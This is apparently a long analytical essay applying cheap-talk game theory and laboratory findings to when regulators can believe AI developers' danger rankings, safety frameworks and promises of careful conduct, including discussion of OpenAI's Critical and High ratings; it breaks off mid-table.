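The announcement was weaker evidence of restraint. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August it halted only the work that fell short of its new controls, and the release began 27 days after the first warning. The wording left OpenAI to decide whether "cannot rule out" counted as reaching the threshold and whether the new controls were good enough.

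OpenAI's use of the Critical label also makes its High label more informative. In the August announcement, it said it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. Until a model was rated Critical, outsiders could not know whether OpenAI would ever use that label, so they learned little from a High rating. Now that OpenAI has used it once and accepted some restrictions as a result, outsiders will have somewhat more reason to believe that the next model it rates High is not Critical.

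## Statements that compare one danger with another

OpenAI rates each model separately for biological, cyber and self-improvement dangers, so outsiders can also see from the ratings which danger it thinks is the most advanced. Outsiders can sometimes believe this comparison even when they have no reason to believe any single rating. In the one-dimensional model, a developer could convey something only if it wanted roughly what the regulator wanted. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, study speakers whose wishes don't depend on the facts, such as a salesperson who wants the sale however bad the product is. Nobody should believe such a speaker on a single question, but they prove that if the speaker knows the answers to two or more questions, the listener can always believe some comparison between the answers.

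### Why lying gains nothing

Let cyber danger and biological danger each be a number between 0 and 1, independent of each other, with every value equally likely. The regulator restricts each danger according to its expected level, and the developer wants as little total restriction as possible.

Now let the developer say only which danger is worse. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3.

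| Statement | Cyber restriction | Biological restriction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| "Cyber is the worse" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| "Biology is the worse" | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

A lie would shift restriction from one danger to the other without reducing the total, so the developer has no reason to lie. The regulator benefits because the variance of its estimate of each danger falls by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18. A regulator with 12 inspectors could then assign eight to the greater danger and four to the lesser, instead of six to each.

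Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, describe a stronger reason for honesty than having no reason to lie. If a developer minds a restriction less when the danger is real, perhaps because an incident would hurt it too, it prefers the heavier restriction to fall on the worse danger, so it strictly prefers to give the true ranking. They also show that longer rankings convey more. If a developer ranks nine independent dangers, the regulator's estimates run from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the average variance of its beliefs about each danger falls by 80%.

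### When one danger costs more to restrict

Suppose that cyber restrictions cost the developer twice as much as biological ones. Saying "cyber" would cost it 2 × 2/3 + 1/3, or 1.67, while saying "biology" would cost 1.33. The developer would always say "biology", whichever danger was greater, so the simple ranking would carry no information.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh recover a credible statement by tilting the line that divides the two messages. The developer says "biology" if the biological danger is above 1/2 + s × (cyber danger − 1/2), and "cyber" otherwise. A slope s of 1 gives the simple ranking. For other slopes, the regulator's estimates become:

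after "cyber": cyber 1/2 + s/6, biology 1/4 + s²/12

after "biology": cyber 1/2 − s/6, biology 3/4 − s²/12

If cyber restrictions cost k times as much, the two messages cost the developer the same when k × s/3 = 1/2 − s²/6, which gives

s = √(k² + 3) − k

| Relative cost of cyber restrictions (k) | Slope (s) | Estimates after "cyber" (cyber, biology) | Estimates after "biology" (cyber, biology) | Cyber variance removed | Biological variance removed |
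|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.61, 0.28 | 0.39, 0.72 | 14% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.56, 0.26 | 0.44, 0.74 | 4% | 69% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.52, 0.25 | 0.48, 0.75 | 1% | 74% |

As the costs diverge, the regulator learns less about the danger that costs the developer more and more about the one that costs it less, but it doesn't learn less in total. A cost ratio of 4 matches an example in Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a news network gains four times as much from exaggerating one political scandal as from exaggerating another. The audience should react only slightly when the network plays up the first scandal, and strongly when it plays up the second.

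The tilted line is hard to put into words, but when the ratio is 2, the developer can instead say whether the cyber danger is more than twice the biological one. If it says yes, the regulator's estimates become 0.67 for cyber and 0.17 for biology, and if it says no, they become 0.44 and 0.61. The developer's loss is 1.5 either way. The regulator learns a little less than it would from the tilted line.

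### What the result requires

The regulator has to know the developer's relative costs to interpret the statement "cyber". The developer's preferences also must not depend on the facts. If they partly do, as in the one-dimensional model, very unequal stakes can make comparison impossible. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a bias of 1/2 on each question, which is twice the level at which a speaker's statements about a single question stop carrying information. They find that a comparison still works if the speaker cares less than three times as much about one question as the other. With a bias of 1, the limit falls to five-thirds.

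Unequal biases are sometimes less of an obstacle. In one of their examples, restated for a developer that wants leniency, the bias is 1/4 on biology and 1 on cyber. The developer could say nothing credible about either danger alone. By discussing both, it can credibly give a grave biological warning, which raises the biological estimate to 0.89 but makes the cyber estimate 0.46 instead of 0.51. That small reduction matters a lot to the developer because its bias on cyber is so large.

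The regulator must also respond to the two dangers separately. If it restricts the whole model according to the worse of its two estimates, the restriction rises from 0.50 to 0.67 whichever danger the developer ranks higher, so the developer would prefer to say nothing. Safety frameworks work somewhat like this, since reaching a single threshold triggers safeguards. They may therefore discourage frank comparisons.

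The opposite happens if two agencies must both agree to restrict the model. Chakraborty and Harbaugh analyse a jury in which one group cares about guilt and another about whether the defendant deserves punishment. If each group convicts with a probability equal to its estimate, a defence lawyer who stays silent faces a 25% chance of a unanimous conviction. Revealing which part of the case is stronger cuts this to 2/3 × 1/3, or 22%. The jurors are better informed but worse off on average, because each group can now more easily block a conviction the other wants. A truthful ranking of dangers could likewise help a developer and harm the public.

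### Two developers and two dangers

A second speaker can reveal even the total that the first wants to hide. Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, both know the cyber and biological dangers of a common type of model. Cyber restrictions cost Alpha twice as much as biological ones, so it cares only about 2 × cyber + biology. Beta's costs are reversed, so it cares only about cyber + 2 × biology.

The regulator asks each developer for the sum that determines the other's costs. Each developer's costs then depend only on the other's report, so neither can reduce its own costs by lying. If the cyber danger is 0.6 and the biological danger 0.3, Alpha reports 1.2 and Beta reports 1.5. Only one pair of dangers fits both reports, so the regulator learns both dangers exactly.

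This is a simplified version of a result in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002). Battaglini proved that with more than one speaker and several dimensions, full revelation is almost always possible, however large the conflict of interest. In Sobel's case, where two speakers report on the same facts, honesty depended on their biases being small.

The method works only if the developers' costs differ in the right way. If cyber restrictions cost both developers twice as much, both would want to understate the same sum, and neither could report it credibly. Developers that sell similar products may well be in this position. They also rarely know the same facts about an unreleased model. And since each report determines the other developer's burden, friendly developers could agree to report low, and hostile ones would exaggerate.

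Reports can also contradict each other. If Alpha reported 0.4 and Beta 2.8, the cyber danger would have to be 1.73 on a scale that stops at 1. The regulator would know that somebody had lied, but not who. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) reports that later theorists found far less scope for full revelation on a bounded scale once they put plausible limits on how the listener treats contradictions.

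Lai and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory with four possible states of the world. Listeners generally identified the true state more often with two advisers than with one. Advisers were much more honest when each could speak only about their own question, and listeners then almost always followed the advice. Honesty fell when the researchers removed one of the four states, so that two reports could point to a state that didn't exist. Lai and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Vespa and Wilson with many more possible states, in which advisers exaggerated and usually revealed only part of what they knew. For a regulator, these results suggest asking each developer a narrow question in which it has little stake, rather than asking for its overall view of the danger.

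### Comparisons that developers make

When a developer says which risk is most urgent, the listener should first consider how much business the developer would lose by acting on each one. Filters against pathogen design turn away few paying customers, while limits on hacking can also frustrate programmers and security researchers. A developer that wanted to limit lost sales would call biology more urgent whether or not it was, so its ranking is weak evidence that biology is the greater danger. Comparisons between a present danger and a distant one are even less reliable. Rules for superintelligent systems that don't exist yet cost a developer nothing this year, so it could call them the priority simply to draw attention away from its current products.

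Comparisons between a developer's own models seem more reliable, because the same company assesses both in similar ways. In August 2026, OpenAI compared Astra's hacking ability with that of its earlier models. This raised concern about one product and lowered it about others, as a credible comparison should. But outsiders already expected the newer model to be better at hacking, so they learned little from the ranking that they hadn't learned from the ratings. They would have learned more if OpenAI had ranked an older model as more dangerous.

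A comparison also loses its credibility if outsiders already know how dangerous the older model is. Saying that the new model is no riskier can then only reduce restrictions on the new model. The developer gives up nothing by saying it, so the statement is no more credible than any other reassurance.

A developer's statement about which safeguard it trusts least is probably the most credible of these comparisons if the regulator responds by moving effort from the stronger safeguards to the weakest. The developer then pays for about the same amount of work whichever safeguard it names. If the regulator instead delays the release until the developer has fixed the weakest safeguard, the developer has a motive to name the one it can fix fastest. Attackers can also use an honest ranking, so a developer may be willing to give one only in private.

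### What a ranking says about the overall danger

A ranking of dangers does not show how dangerous a model is overall. A model with a cyber danger of 0.9 and a biological danger of 0.8 gets the same ranking as one with 0.2 and 0.1. No better-designed ranking would fix this, because the regulator can believe the developer only if the statement leaves the expected total unchanged. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that a speaker who wants to lower the listener's estimate of a weighted total of several dangers can reveal almost everything about them except that total.

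It also matters whether the dangers are independent. They probably are not, since a more capable model is likely to be better at both hacking and biology. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe an analyst who ranks many stocks whose values all depend partly on the market. The ranking eventually reveals how each stock differs from the market, but never whether the market is high or low. In the same way, a long ranking of dangers could reveal where a model is unusually strong or weak, but not how capable it is in general.

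Rankings can therefore help a regulator decide where to send its inspectors, but not whether to allow a release. That decision requires evidence of how great the danger is, either from outside tests or from a developer whose costs differ.

### Rankings that hurt rivals

Developers might also rank highest whichever danger would bring the most regulation on their rivals. Suppose biological restrictions would hurt a developer's rivals so much that the developer would gain as much from them as it would lose from equally strict cyber restrictions. It would always say that biology is the greater danger, so a regulator that knew this should ignore the ranking.

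This developer can credibly report the overall level of danger. Both estimates rise to 2/3 if it says the two dangers add up to more than 1, and fall to 1/3 if it says they add up to less. In either case, its gain from biological restrictions cancels its loss from cyber restrictions, so it has no reason to lie. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a political campaign with similar motives, which can credibly praise its own candidate only in a way that also improves the public's opinion of the opponent.

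The regulator may not know a developer's motive. Suppose that 90 of 100 developers want the least total restriction and the other 10 want to burden their rivals. On average, 45 of the 90 will truthfully say "biology", and the other 10 developers will say it regardless of the facts. "Biology" then raises the biological estimate to 0.64 instead of 0.67. "Cyber" comes only from truthful developers, so it still raises the cyber estimate to 0.67. Either statement leaves the total at 1, so the 90 are still willing to tell the truth. If half the developers wanted to burden rivals, "biology" would raise the estimate only to 0.56.

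Chakraborty and Harbaugh also show that a credible statement exists whenever there are more dangers to compare than possible motives. OpenAI's three categories would be enough for two motives, but outsiders could easily suspect more than two.

A listener can often guess why a developer ranks one danger above another by asking whom the rule supported by that ranking would hurt. A ban on publishing model weights would do little harm to a developer that keeps its weights private, but it could put a rival that publishes them out of business. The listener should therefore discount the first developer's claim that published weights are the greatest danger, and treat the same claim from the rival as much stronger evidence.

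## When a promise about future conduct deserves belief

A listener's trust can change whether a developer wants to keep a promise, but it doesn't affect whether a ranking of dangers is true.

### Two tests for a promise

Farrell and Rabin illustrate a credible promise with Susan and Roberto, who work in the same building and want to eat together. Their town has three good restaurants and a poor one. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at a good one, 1 if they meet at the poor one, and nothing or worse if they miss each other. As they leave work, Susan says she is going to Eatery 2.

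Roberto can reason that Susan wants him to believe her if she really is going there, but not if she is going somewhere else, because then she would end up eating alone. And if she thinks he believes her, she will still want to go, because she expects to find him there.

The answers to the first two questions make Susan's statement self-signalling, meaning she wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true. The answer to the last makes it self-committing, meaning his belief gives her a reason to do what she said. The first two questions also apply to claims of fact, but the last applies only to promises. Farrell and Rabin hold that a promise must be self-committing to be credible, and that it seems highly credible if it is also self-signalling.

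### Three promises of care

Suppose a developer promises to finish a full set of safety tests on its next model before releasing it, however long they take. A regulator decides whether to trust the promise. The developer then chooses careful or fast conduct, which the regulator can't observe until later. The table gives invented payoffs for the developer in three situations.

| Situation | Trusted, careful | Trusted, fast | Not trusted, careful | Not trusted, fast |
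|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed always pays, and trust brings leniency | 6 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Care pays if trusted, and trust brings leniency | 9 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Trust brings a close partnership | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The promise fails both tests when the developer does better with speed whatever the regulator does. If the regulator is lenient, the developer gets 8 from speed and only 6 from care, so it will break its promise. A developer that plans to be fast also gets more from leniency (8) than from restriction (3), so it will make the promise too. The developer would be better off with care and leniency than with speed and restriction, but it can't reach that outcome by making a promise. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Farrell and Rabin illustrate with Susan and Roberto, partners in a joint project who each do better by slacking, whatever the other does. Susan's promise to work hard is worthless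 because she would like Roberto to work hard even if she plans to slack.

Care might be the better choice for a developer if a lenient regulator let hospitals and banks adopt a well-tested model at once, and if that early adoption was worth more than a few months' lead. A trusted developer then gets 9 from care and 8 from speed, so the promise is self-committing. But a developer that has already settled on speed gets 8 if the regulator is lenient and 7 if it is restrictive, so it also wants to be trusted, and the promise is not self-signalling.

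The economist Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Farrell and Rabin retell his example as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, whose payoffs match those of the developer that gains from care if trusted. Each gets 9 if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing, while one who catches rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both compete for rabbits. Artemis therefore wants Calliope to hunt stag even if she plans to catch rabbits herself. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

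A self-committing promise also depends on the developer expecting to be trusted. If it puts the chance of trust at q, care is worth 9q and speed 8q + 7(1 − q), so care is better only if q is above 7/8. A developer could make the promise sincerely, then cut corners because it concludes that the regulator doubts the promise. The breach would seem to confirm the regulator's doubts, even though those doubts had caused it.

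The results are different if the regulator responds to a promise it trusts by working closely with the company. It might place its own engineers there, share secret intelligence about likely attackers, and rely on the company's tests in its own planning. A careful developer benefits from this help and gets 9 rather than 6. A fast developer would get only 3, because government engineers would see it skip tests, so it would rather be left alone and get 7. The promise passes both tests because only a developer that intends to be careful wants the regulator's trust, and a developer that has that trust gets more from being careful (9) than from being fast (3).

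The developer could use the same words in all three situations. Their credibility depends on both what the developer promises and what listeners do if they believe it. Careless developers have a reason to promise care if the regulator responds with less scrutiny, and a reason not to if it responds with more. The partnership, though, must give the engineers access to the company's most important work. Otherwise, a fast developer might get 8 from the partnership instead of 3, and it would then make the promise too.

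### Penalties for a broken promise

Listeners can also discourage insincere promises by how they react to a breach. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms, one of which offers to cut its output if the other does the same. The same argument applies to developers that promise each other to slow down. Suppose two developers each earn 5 a year while they race and 9 while both go slowly. A developer that races against a slow rival earns 12 that year, and both race from then on. A developer that breaks the promise gains 3 once and then loses 4 in every later year, so the promise is self-committing if the developer cares enough about the future. But even a developer that intends to race from the start wants its rival to believe the promise, because it would then earn 12 instead of 5 in the first year.

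Farrell and Rabin note that such an offer becomes self-signalling if the punishment leaves the cheat worse off than if nobody had stopped competing. In this example, the cheat gains 7 in the first year by deceiving its rival. If the rival and disappointed customers then held the cheat's earnings to 3 a year instead of 5 for four years, it would lose 8, so it would have done better never to make the promise.

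The penalty must fall on broken promises, not on speed in general. If customers punished every fast developer equally, a developer that planned to be fast would have nothing to lose by pledging, and lying would still bring in an extra 7. Customers must therefore treat a developer that abandons a pledge more harshly than an equally fast rival that never made one, even though this can seem unfair.

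The same reasoning shows how large the penalty for breaking a promise must be in the regulator's cases. When a trusted developer does better by being careful, a penalty above 1 makes the promise self-signalling, because a fast developer would then get less than 7 from leniency. When speed is always better for the developer, a penalty above 2 makes the promise self-committing, but only a penalty above 5 stops fast developers from wanting to be trusted. If outsiders would discover only half of all breaches, these penalties would have to be twice as large.

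Two promises that each pass both tests can still conflict and fail to coordinate the developers who make them. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, considers firms that might enter a market with room for only one of them, and finds that talk coordinates them only partly if their interests conflict even slightly. He notes that choosing a common technical standard can create the same problem. Two developers might each announce their own method of safety testing, intend to use it, and hope the other will adopt it. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reports that pairs of players with payoffs of this kind coordinated 95% of the time if only one could speak, 55% if both spoke at once, and 41% if neither could.

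### Does it matter when the speaker decides?

Farrell heard Aumann's objection from him before it was published and answered it in print in 1988. He wrote, in a passage Charness quotes, that the objection is compelling if the speaker chooses its conduct before its message. If the speaker talks first, Farrell thought, "matters are rather unclear".

A developer that does better with care than with speed when the regulator trusts it will claim to be careful even if it has already chosen speed, because it then gets 8 if trusted and 7 if not. If its choice is still open and it expects the regulator to trust it, it can get 9 by promising care and keeping the promise, and at most 8 by any plan that involves speed, so it has no reason to plan a deception. But it will keep the promise only if it expects to be trusted, and the regulator should trust it only if it expects the developer to keep the promise.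 Charness points out that both Aumann's view and Farrell's are internally consistent.

Schlag and Vida (2013), in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*, modeled the disagreement formally. In their model, if Artemis speaks before choosing, both hunters go after the stag. If she speaks after choosing, her words change nothing, and the hunters may end up with either stag or rabbits. Schlag and Vida assume that listeners believe a message whenever the speaker would have no reason to lie if they did. The model therefore shows that Farrell's position is coherent, but it can't show whether real listeners are so trusting.

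Jamison (2012), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, reaches a conclusion close to Farrell's with a model in which players can talk for as long as they like. An announcement is initially credible if it is self-committing, whether or not it is self-signalling, and players who choose their messages well reach an efficient outcome. Aumann would presumably reject that starting assumption, since he denies that being self-committing is enough to make an announcement credible.

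Outsiders applying Farrell's reply to a developer should look for signs that it was still undecided when it made the promise. A promise of six months of testing is more believable before the developer has set a launch date than after it has told customers to expect the model in three months. Different people may also write the pledge and set the schedule. If the product team has already chosen a fast release, Aumann's objection applies even if the executive who announces the pledge is sincere.

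### Two experiments on Aumann's objection

Charness tested both views on 252 participants, nearly all students, at a university in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds he paired them randomly and anonymously, and one member of each pair marked a slip of paper to show whether they intended to play A, the safe move, or B, the cooperative one. The payoffs followed the stag hunt, and one version used Aumann's numbers multiplied by ten. In some sessions the speakers chose their move after sending the message. In others they had to record their move first, and the listeners knew this. Charness also ran sessions without messages and sessions with prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

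| Condition | Speakers who announced cooperation | Of these, speakers who cooperated | Listeners who cooperated after this announcement | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 56% | 38% |
| Stag hunt, no messages | n/a | n/a | n/a | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 8% | 2% |

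When student speakers made the promise before choosing their action, it worked almost perfectly, even though it was not self-signalling. They seem to have kept promises that were in their interest to keep, and their listeners seem to have expected this. Conscience alone doesn't explain the result, because in the prisoner's dilemma nine out of ten speakers who promised to cooperate broke their word.

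Reversing the order lowered cooperation, largely as Farrell had predicted, but the averages hide large differences between groups. The participants played in six separate groups. Nearly everyone cooperated in two of them, cooperation soon collapsed in another two, and the last two were still mixed after ten rounds. In Charness's most cautious statistical test, these results don't differ significantly from those without messages, though less cautious tests suggest that the messages helped a little.

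Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. In their main experiment, 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In half of the sessions, both partners first simultaneously announced their intended moves by computer. If both took a risky cooperative move, each got 1,000 points, but a player who took it alone got nothing. The two games tested differed only in the payoff from the safe move. In one it was always 800, so a player who planned to play safe had no reason to mislead the other. In the other it was 900 if the partner took the risk and 700 if not, so Aumann's objection applied. They report these results in the study's 1997 working paper.

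| Payoff from the safe move | Both took the risk, without messages | Both took the risk, with messages | Agreements to take the risk that both kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 whatever the partner did | 2% | 70% | 137 of 148 |
| 900 if the partner took the risk, 700 if not | 5.5% | 18.5% | 32 of 130 |

Players announced the risky move about equally often in both games, but in the game where Aumann's objection applied, pairs kept only a quarter of their agreements. Given how others played that game, the most profitable plan was to announce the risky move and then play safe.

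Charness later repeated this game in Barcelona with the same payoffs, but only one player sent a message, in writing. Every sender announced the risky move, and both players took it 84% of the time. The payoffs therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree. Charness suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that a written message may be more credible than a computerised one, or that the two groups of students expected their partners to behave differently. The first explanation fits poorly with an earlier stag hunt in Crawford's survey, where pairs reached the efficient outcome 90% of the time if both players sent messages and 53% if only one did. Aumann's objection applied less strongly to that game, though, because a player who chose the safe move earned the same whatever the partner did.

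In both studies, messages increased cooperation even when they were not self-signalling, so Aumann's claim that such messages cannot help is too strong. But the Manchester results show that a self-committing promise can fail most of the time, so a regulator shouldn't rely on one just because the developer would gain by keeping it. If the developer always gains by moving fast, the regulator should give the promise almost no weight and look at the developer's record instead. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared cheap talk with information about players' past behaviour, and found the information about past behaviour more useful in games where talk should not be credible.

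Clark and colleagues also ran a game that passed both tests. The safe move paid 900 if the partner also played safe and 700 if not, so players who planned to play safe wanted their partners to know it. Players kept most of their agreements, including 18 of 25 to take the risk and 21 of 22 to play safe. But only about half of the announcements were for the risky move, probably because playing safe together paid nearly as much as taking the risk together. Similarly, a regulator that offered developers a close partnership might get more honest statements but not more careful conduct, since some developers would honestly decline.

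### If the regulator does not know the developer's payoffs

The players in these experiments knew each other's payoffs, but a regulator can't be sure whether a developer would gain from being careful or would always do better by moving fast. *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, by Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli, studies a similar mix of players, in which some always do best by not cooperating and others want to cooperate if their partner does.

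Suppose the regulator has the same payoffs as Calliope. Leniency brings it 9 if the developer is careful and 0 if the developer is fast, while restriction brings it 8 and 7 in those two cases. It should be lenient only if the chance that the developer will be careful is above 7/8. Now suppose that 90 of 100 developers would be careful if trusted, and the other 10 always do better by being fast. All 100 promise to be careful, the regulator trusts them and is lenient, and 90 keep their promise. If only 80 would be careful if trusted, the regulator restricts all 100. Those 80 then have no reason to be careful, so all 100 are fast.

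Since every developer makes the promise, the regulator can't use it to tell types of developer apart. With 90 willing developers out of 100, the promise can still help the regulator and developers settle on leniency and care when they might otherwise have settled on restriction and speed. It can't do this if only 80 are willing, and a regulator that wants any developers to be careful then needs a way to identify the other 20.

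### Farrell's test for an unexpected statement

Sometimes a developer says something that listeners have no settled way of interpreting. Farrell's 1993 article *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* gives a test for such statements. The listener should believe a new statement if exactly the types it describes would gain from being believed, compared with how the listener treats them now. The earlier claim "our danger is below 0.24" passed this test. Farrell called an equilibrium neologism-proof if no new statement passes it.

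A promise to withhold information can also pass the test. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco before it hires her, it gives her the right job, and she gets 2 and Rayco 5. But she could announce that she will reveal the answer only once she is a manager. If Rayco believes her, it still thinks each task is equally likely to be the right one. It would get 1.5 on average by guessing and 3 by making her a manager, so it makes her a manager. She then gets 3 instead of 2 whichever task is right, so Rayco should believe the announcement. A developer might likewise credibly refuse to describe its safeguards until it has a government contract.

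Suppose that no developer has published a safety framework, and that outsiders treat all developers alike, which gives each a payoff of 5. One developer then publishes a framework that promises to delay any model that crosses a stated threshold. If outsiders believed it, safety-minded engineers would apply for jobs there, and journalists would compare the company's conduct with the framework. A careful developer's payoff would rise to 8, but a fast one's would fall to 4, because the new engineers would object to every shortcut and critics could quote the framework. Only careful developers would gain, so outsiders should believe the framework.

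If belief mainly led to lighter regulation, a fast developer might get 7 by publishing, and outsiders would have no reason to believe the framework. A fast developer might also not want to be the first to publish, because legislators could later make the practice compulsory, as California's did in 2025. But if it expected legislation anyway, it might publish a weak framework first in the hope that the law would copy it.

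Laboratory evidence gives the test some support. Lai and Lim (2018) designed games to evaluate it in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*. Players were more likely to reach an equilibrium in which speakers revealed everything when that equilibrium passed the test. Speakers abandoned an equilibrium in ways that depended on whether the new statement was credible, and listeners' behaviour suggested that they understood why speakers did so.

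The claim about a danger below 0.24 lost its credibility once it became customary, and the same could happen to frameworks. Once all the careful developers have published frameworks, outsiders will conclude that any developer without one is fast, and a fast developer's payoff from staying silent might fall from 5 to 2. It will then publish too, because publishing gets it 4. The first framework could therefore be good evidence of care even if the tenth is no evidence at all. But outsiders who foresee the imitation may doubt even the first, since a fast developer could publish early for the same reason.

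Farrell himself acknowledged that the test rules out every equilibrium in some games. *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria* adds a further difficulty. If the speaker can talk again after the listener has responded to the first message, types that were content to send the same message may then have a reason to send different ones. A developer can similarly clarify or revise its framework after publishing it, so outsiders have to consider what it would want to say next if they believed its current statement.

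Farrell also assumed that the new statement has a clear literal meaning. A framework with vague thresholds doesn't meet this condition, because outsiders can't work out which developers would gain from being believed until they know what the developer has promised.

Farrell designed the test for private facts. A framework consists largely of promises, so it must also be self-committing. A developer may be sincere when it publishes a framework but no longer want to keep its promises when a profitable model is ready for release.

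## One statement to investors, regulators, staff and the public

When a developer publishes a safety framework, engineers read it to decide whether to apply for a job, regulators read it to decide how closely to watch the company, and investors and rivals read it for other reasons. The developer may want these readers to believe different things, but they all see the same words. Having a second audience can make a statement more or less credible.

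### Discipline and subversion

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses the simplest case. The speaker knows which of two states is true. Each audience chooses between two actions, one suited to each state, and the speaker's payoff is the sum of what it gets from the two audiences.

Suppose the danger is either serious or minor. For each audience and each of these two states, the developer's gain from honesty is how much better off it is when that audience believes the truth than when it believes the opposite. In private, the developer will be honest with an audience only if this gain is not negative in either state. In public, it must tell both audiences the same thing, so it will be honest only if its gains from the two audiences add up to at least zero in each state.

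Suppose a developer has two audiences, a regulator and a government security agency that helps protect dangerous models from theft. If the danger is serious, telling the regulator the truth brings restrictions, and the developer's gain is −2. If the danger is minor, the truth brings leniency, and the gain is +3. In a private meeting, the developer would tell the regulator that the danger is minor in either case, so the regulator should ignore the claim. If the agency learns the truth, the developer gains +3 when the danger is serious and +1 when it is minor. A public statement reaches both audiences, so the gains from honesty add up to +1 and +4, and the developer does better by telling the truth in both cases. The regulator now learns the truth because the agency is listening too. Farrell and Gibbons call this effect "discipline".

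Suppose a developer is talking to both its staff and its investors. Staff who know the truth take the right precautions, which is worth +1 to the developer whether the danger is serious or minor. Investors would sell their shares if they learned of a serious danger, so telling them the truth is worth −3 if the danger is serious and +1 if it is minor. The total is −2 for a serious danger and +2 for a minor one. A developer facing a serious danger will therefore call it minor in public, so its staff can't believe a public reassurance that they could have believed in a closed meeting, an effect called subversion.

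With other numbers the model produces three further cases.

| Case | First audience (serious, minor) | Second audience (serious, minor) | Sum | Where the developer can be believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | +1, +2 | +3, +1 | +4, +3 | Everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | −2, +3 | +3, +1 | +1, +4 | In public, and in private with the second audience |
| Mutual discipline | −2, +3 | +3, −2 | +1, +1 | Only in public |
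| Subversion | +1, +1 | −3, +1 | −2, +2 | Only in private with the first audience |
| No communication | −2, +3 | −1, +1 | −3, +4 | Nowhere |

If the developer would be honest with each audience in private, both sums must be positive or zero, so it would also be honest when addressing both together. A developer that would lie to each audience in private can sometimes be honest in public too. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. Neither would believe the firm in private, but both can believe a public statement, because a lie that helps the firm with one audience hurts it with the other. A frontier developer may be in the same position if investors take a dangerous model to be powerful and valuable, since it would then want investors to believe in the danger and regulators to doubt it.

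The outcome depends on which audience matters more. In another of the paper's examples, a firm speaking in private would always tell a potential competitor that the market is poor, but would be honest with the investors who finance it. Both audiences can believe its public statements if it badly needs the investors' money, but neither can if it mainly fears competition.

### When silence is better than honesty

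A developer may avoid clear public statements even when it could make credible ones. The mutual-discipline row is an example, with regulators as the first audience and investors as the second. In the model, an audience that acts on a mistaken belief gives the developer 0. Suppose that, hearing nothing definite, investors assume the developer's AI is powerful and buy shares, while regulators assume the danger is minor and leave the company alone. Silence then brings the developer 3 from investors and 0 from regulators if the danger is serious, and the reverse if it is minor. The total is 3 in both cases, compared with 1 for honesty.

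Farrell and Gibbons illustrate the point with a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted. Naming one would make the other leave, but if the boss reveals nothing, both may stay in hope. This gives developers a motive for vague language even when they have no conflict with any single listener. It applies only when the audiences, if told nothing, would make opposite assumptions. If silence would lead both to assume the same state, the speaker does at least as well by being honest, because it could always produce the same actions by announcing that state.

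With three or more levels of danger, discipline and subversion differ only in degree. A public statement might reveal whether the danger is extreme without distinguishing between the lower levels. The model also assumes that neither audience cares what the other does. This is doubtful for developers, since investors worry a great deal about what regulators might do.

### Laboratory tests

Experiments support the direction of the model's predicted effects more than their size. In *Cheap talk with multiple audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2014) varied the number of listeners and the conflict of interest. Speakers conveyed more information in games where honesty was an equilibrium than in games where the only equilibrium was babbling, and adding a second listener changed what they communicated to the first. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues compared public and private messages in *Cheap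 Talk with Two Audiences*, an experiment with the same title as the original theory paper. They found that public messages disciplined speakers, but the effect was "much weaker than predicted by the theory". They note that a second listener complicates the strategic reasoning.

Weak discipline matters to anyone who relies on a developer's public claims. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious. If discipline worked perfectly, a public claim of minor danger would reduce that chance to zero. If 40% of developers facing a serious danger made the claim anyway, along with all those facing a minor one, it should fall only to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%.

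Listeners can also fail to benefit from good information. Li and Peeters (2016), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, gave an established firm a motive to understate demand to two firms considering entering its market. The established firms were more truthful than theory predicts, and the potential entrants noticed. But the potential entrants didn't use what they had learned to make better decisions, so entry was no more efficient than it could have been without any talk.

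### What each audience does with a danger claim

To apply the model to a developer, we need to know how each audience would respond if it believed the developer's AI was seriously dangerous. The responses below are judgements, and for most audiences the effect could be positive or negative.

| Audience | Likely response if it believes the claim | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
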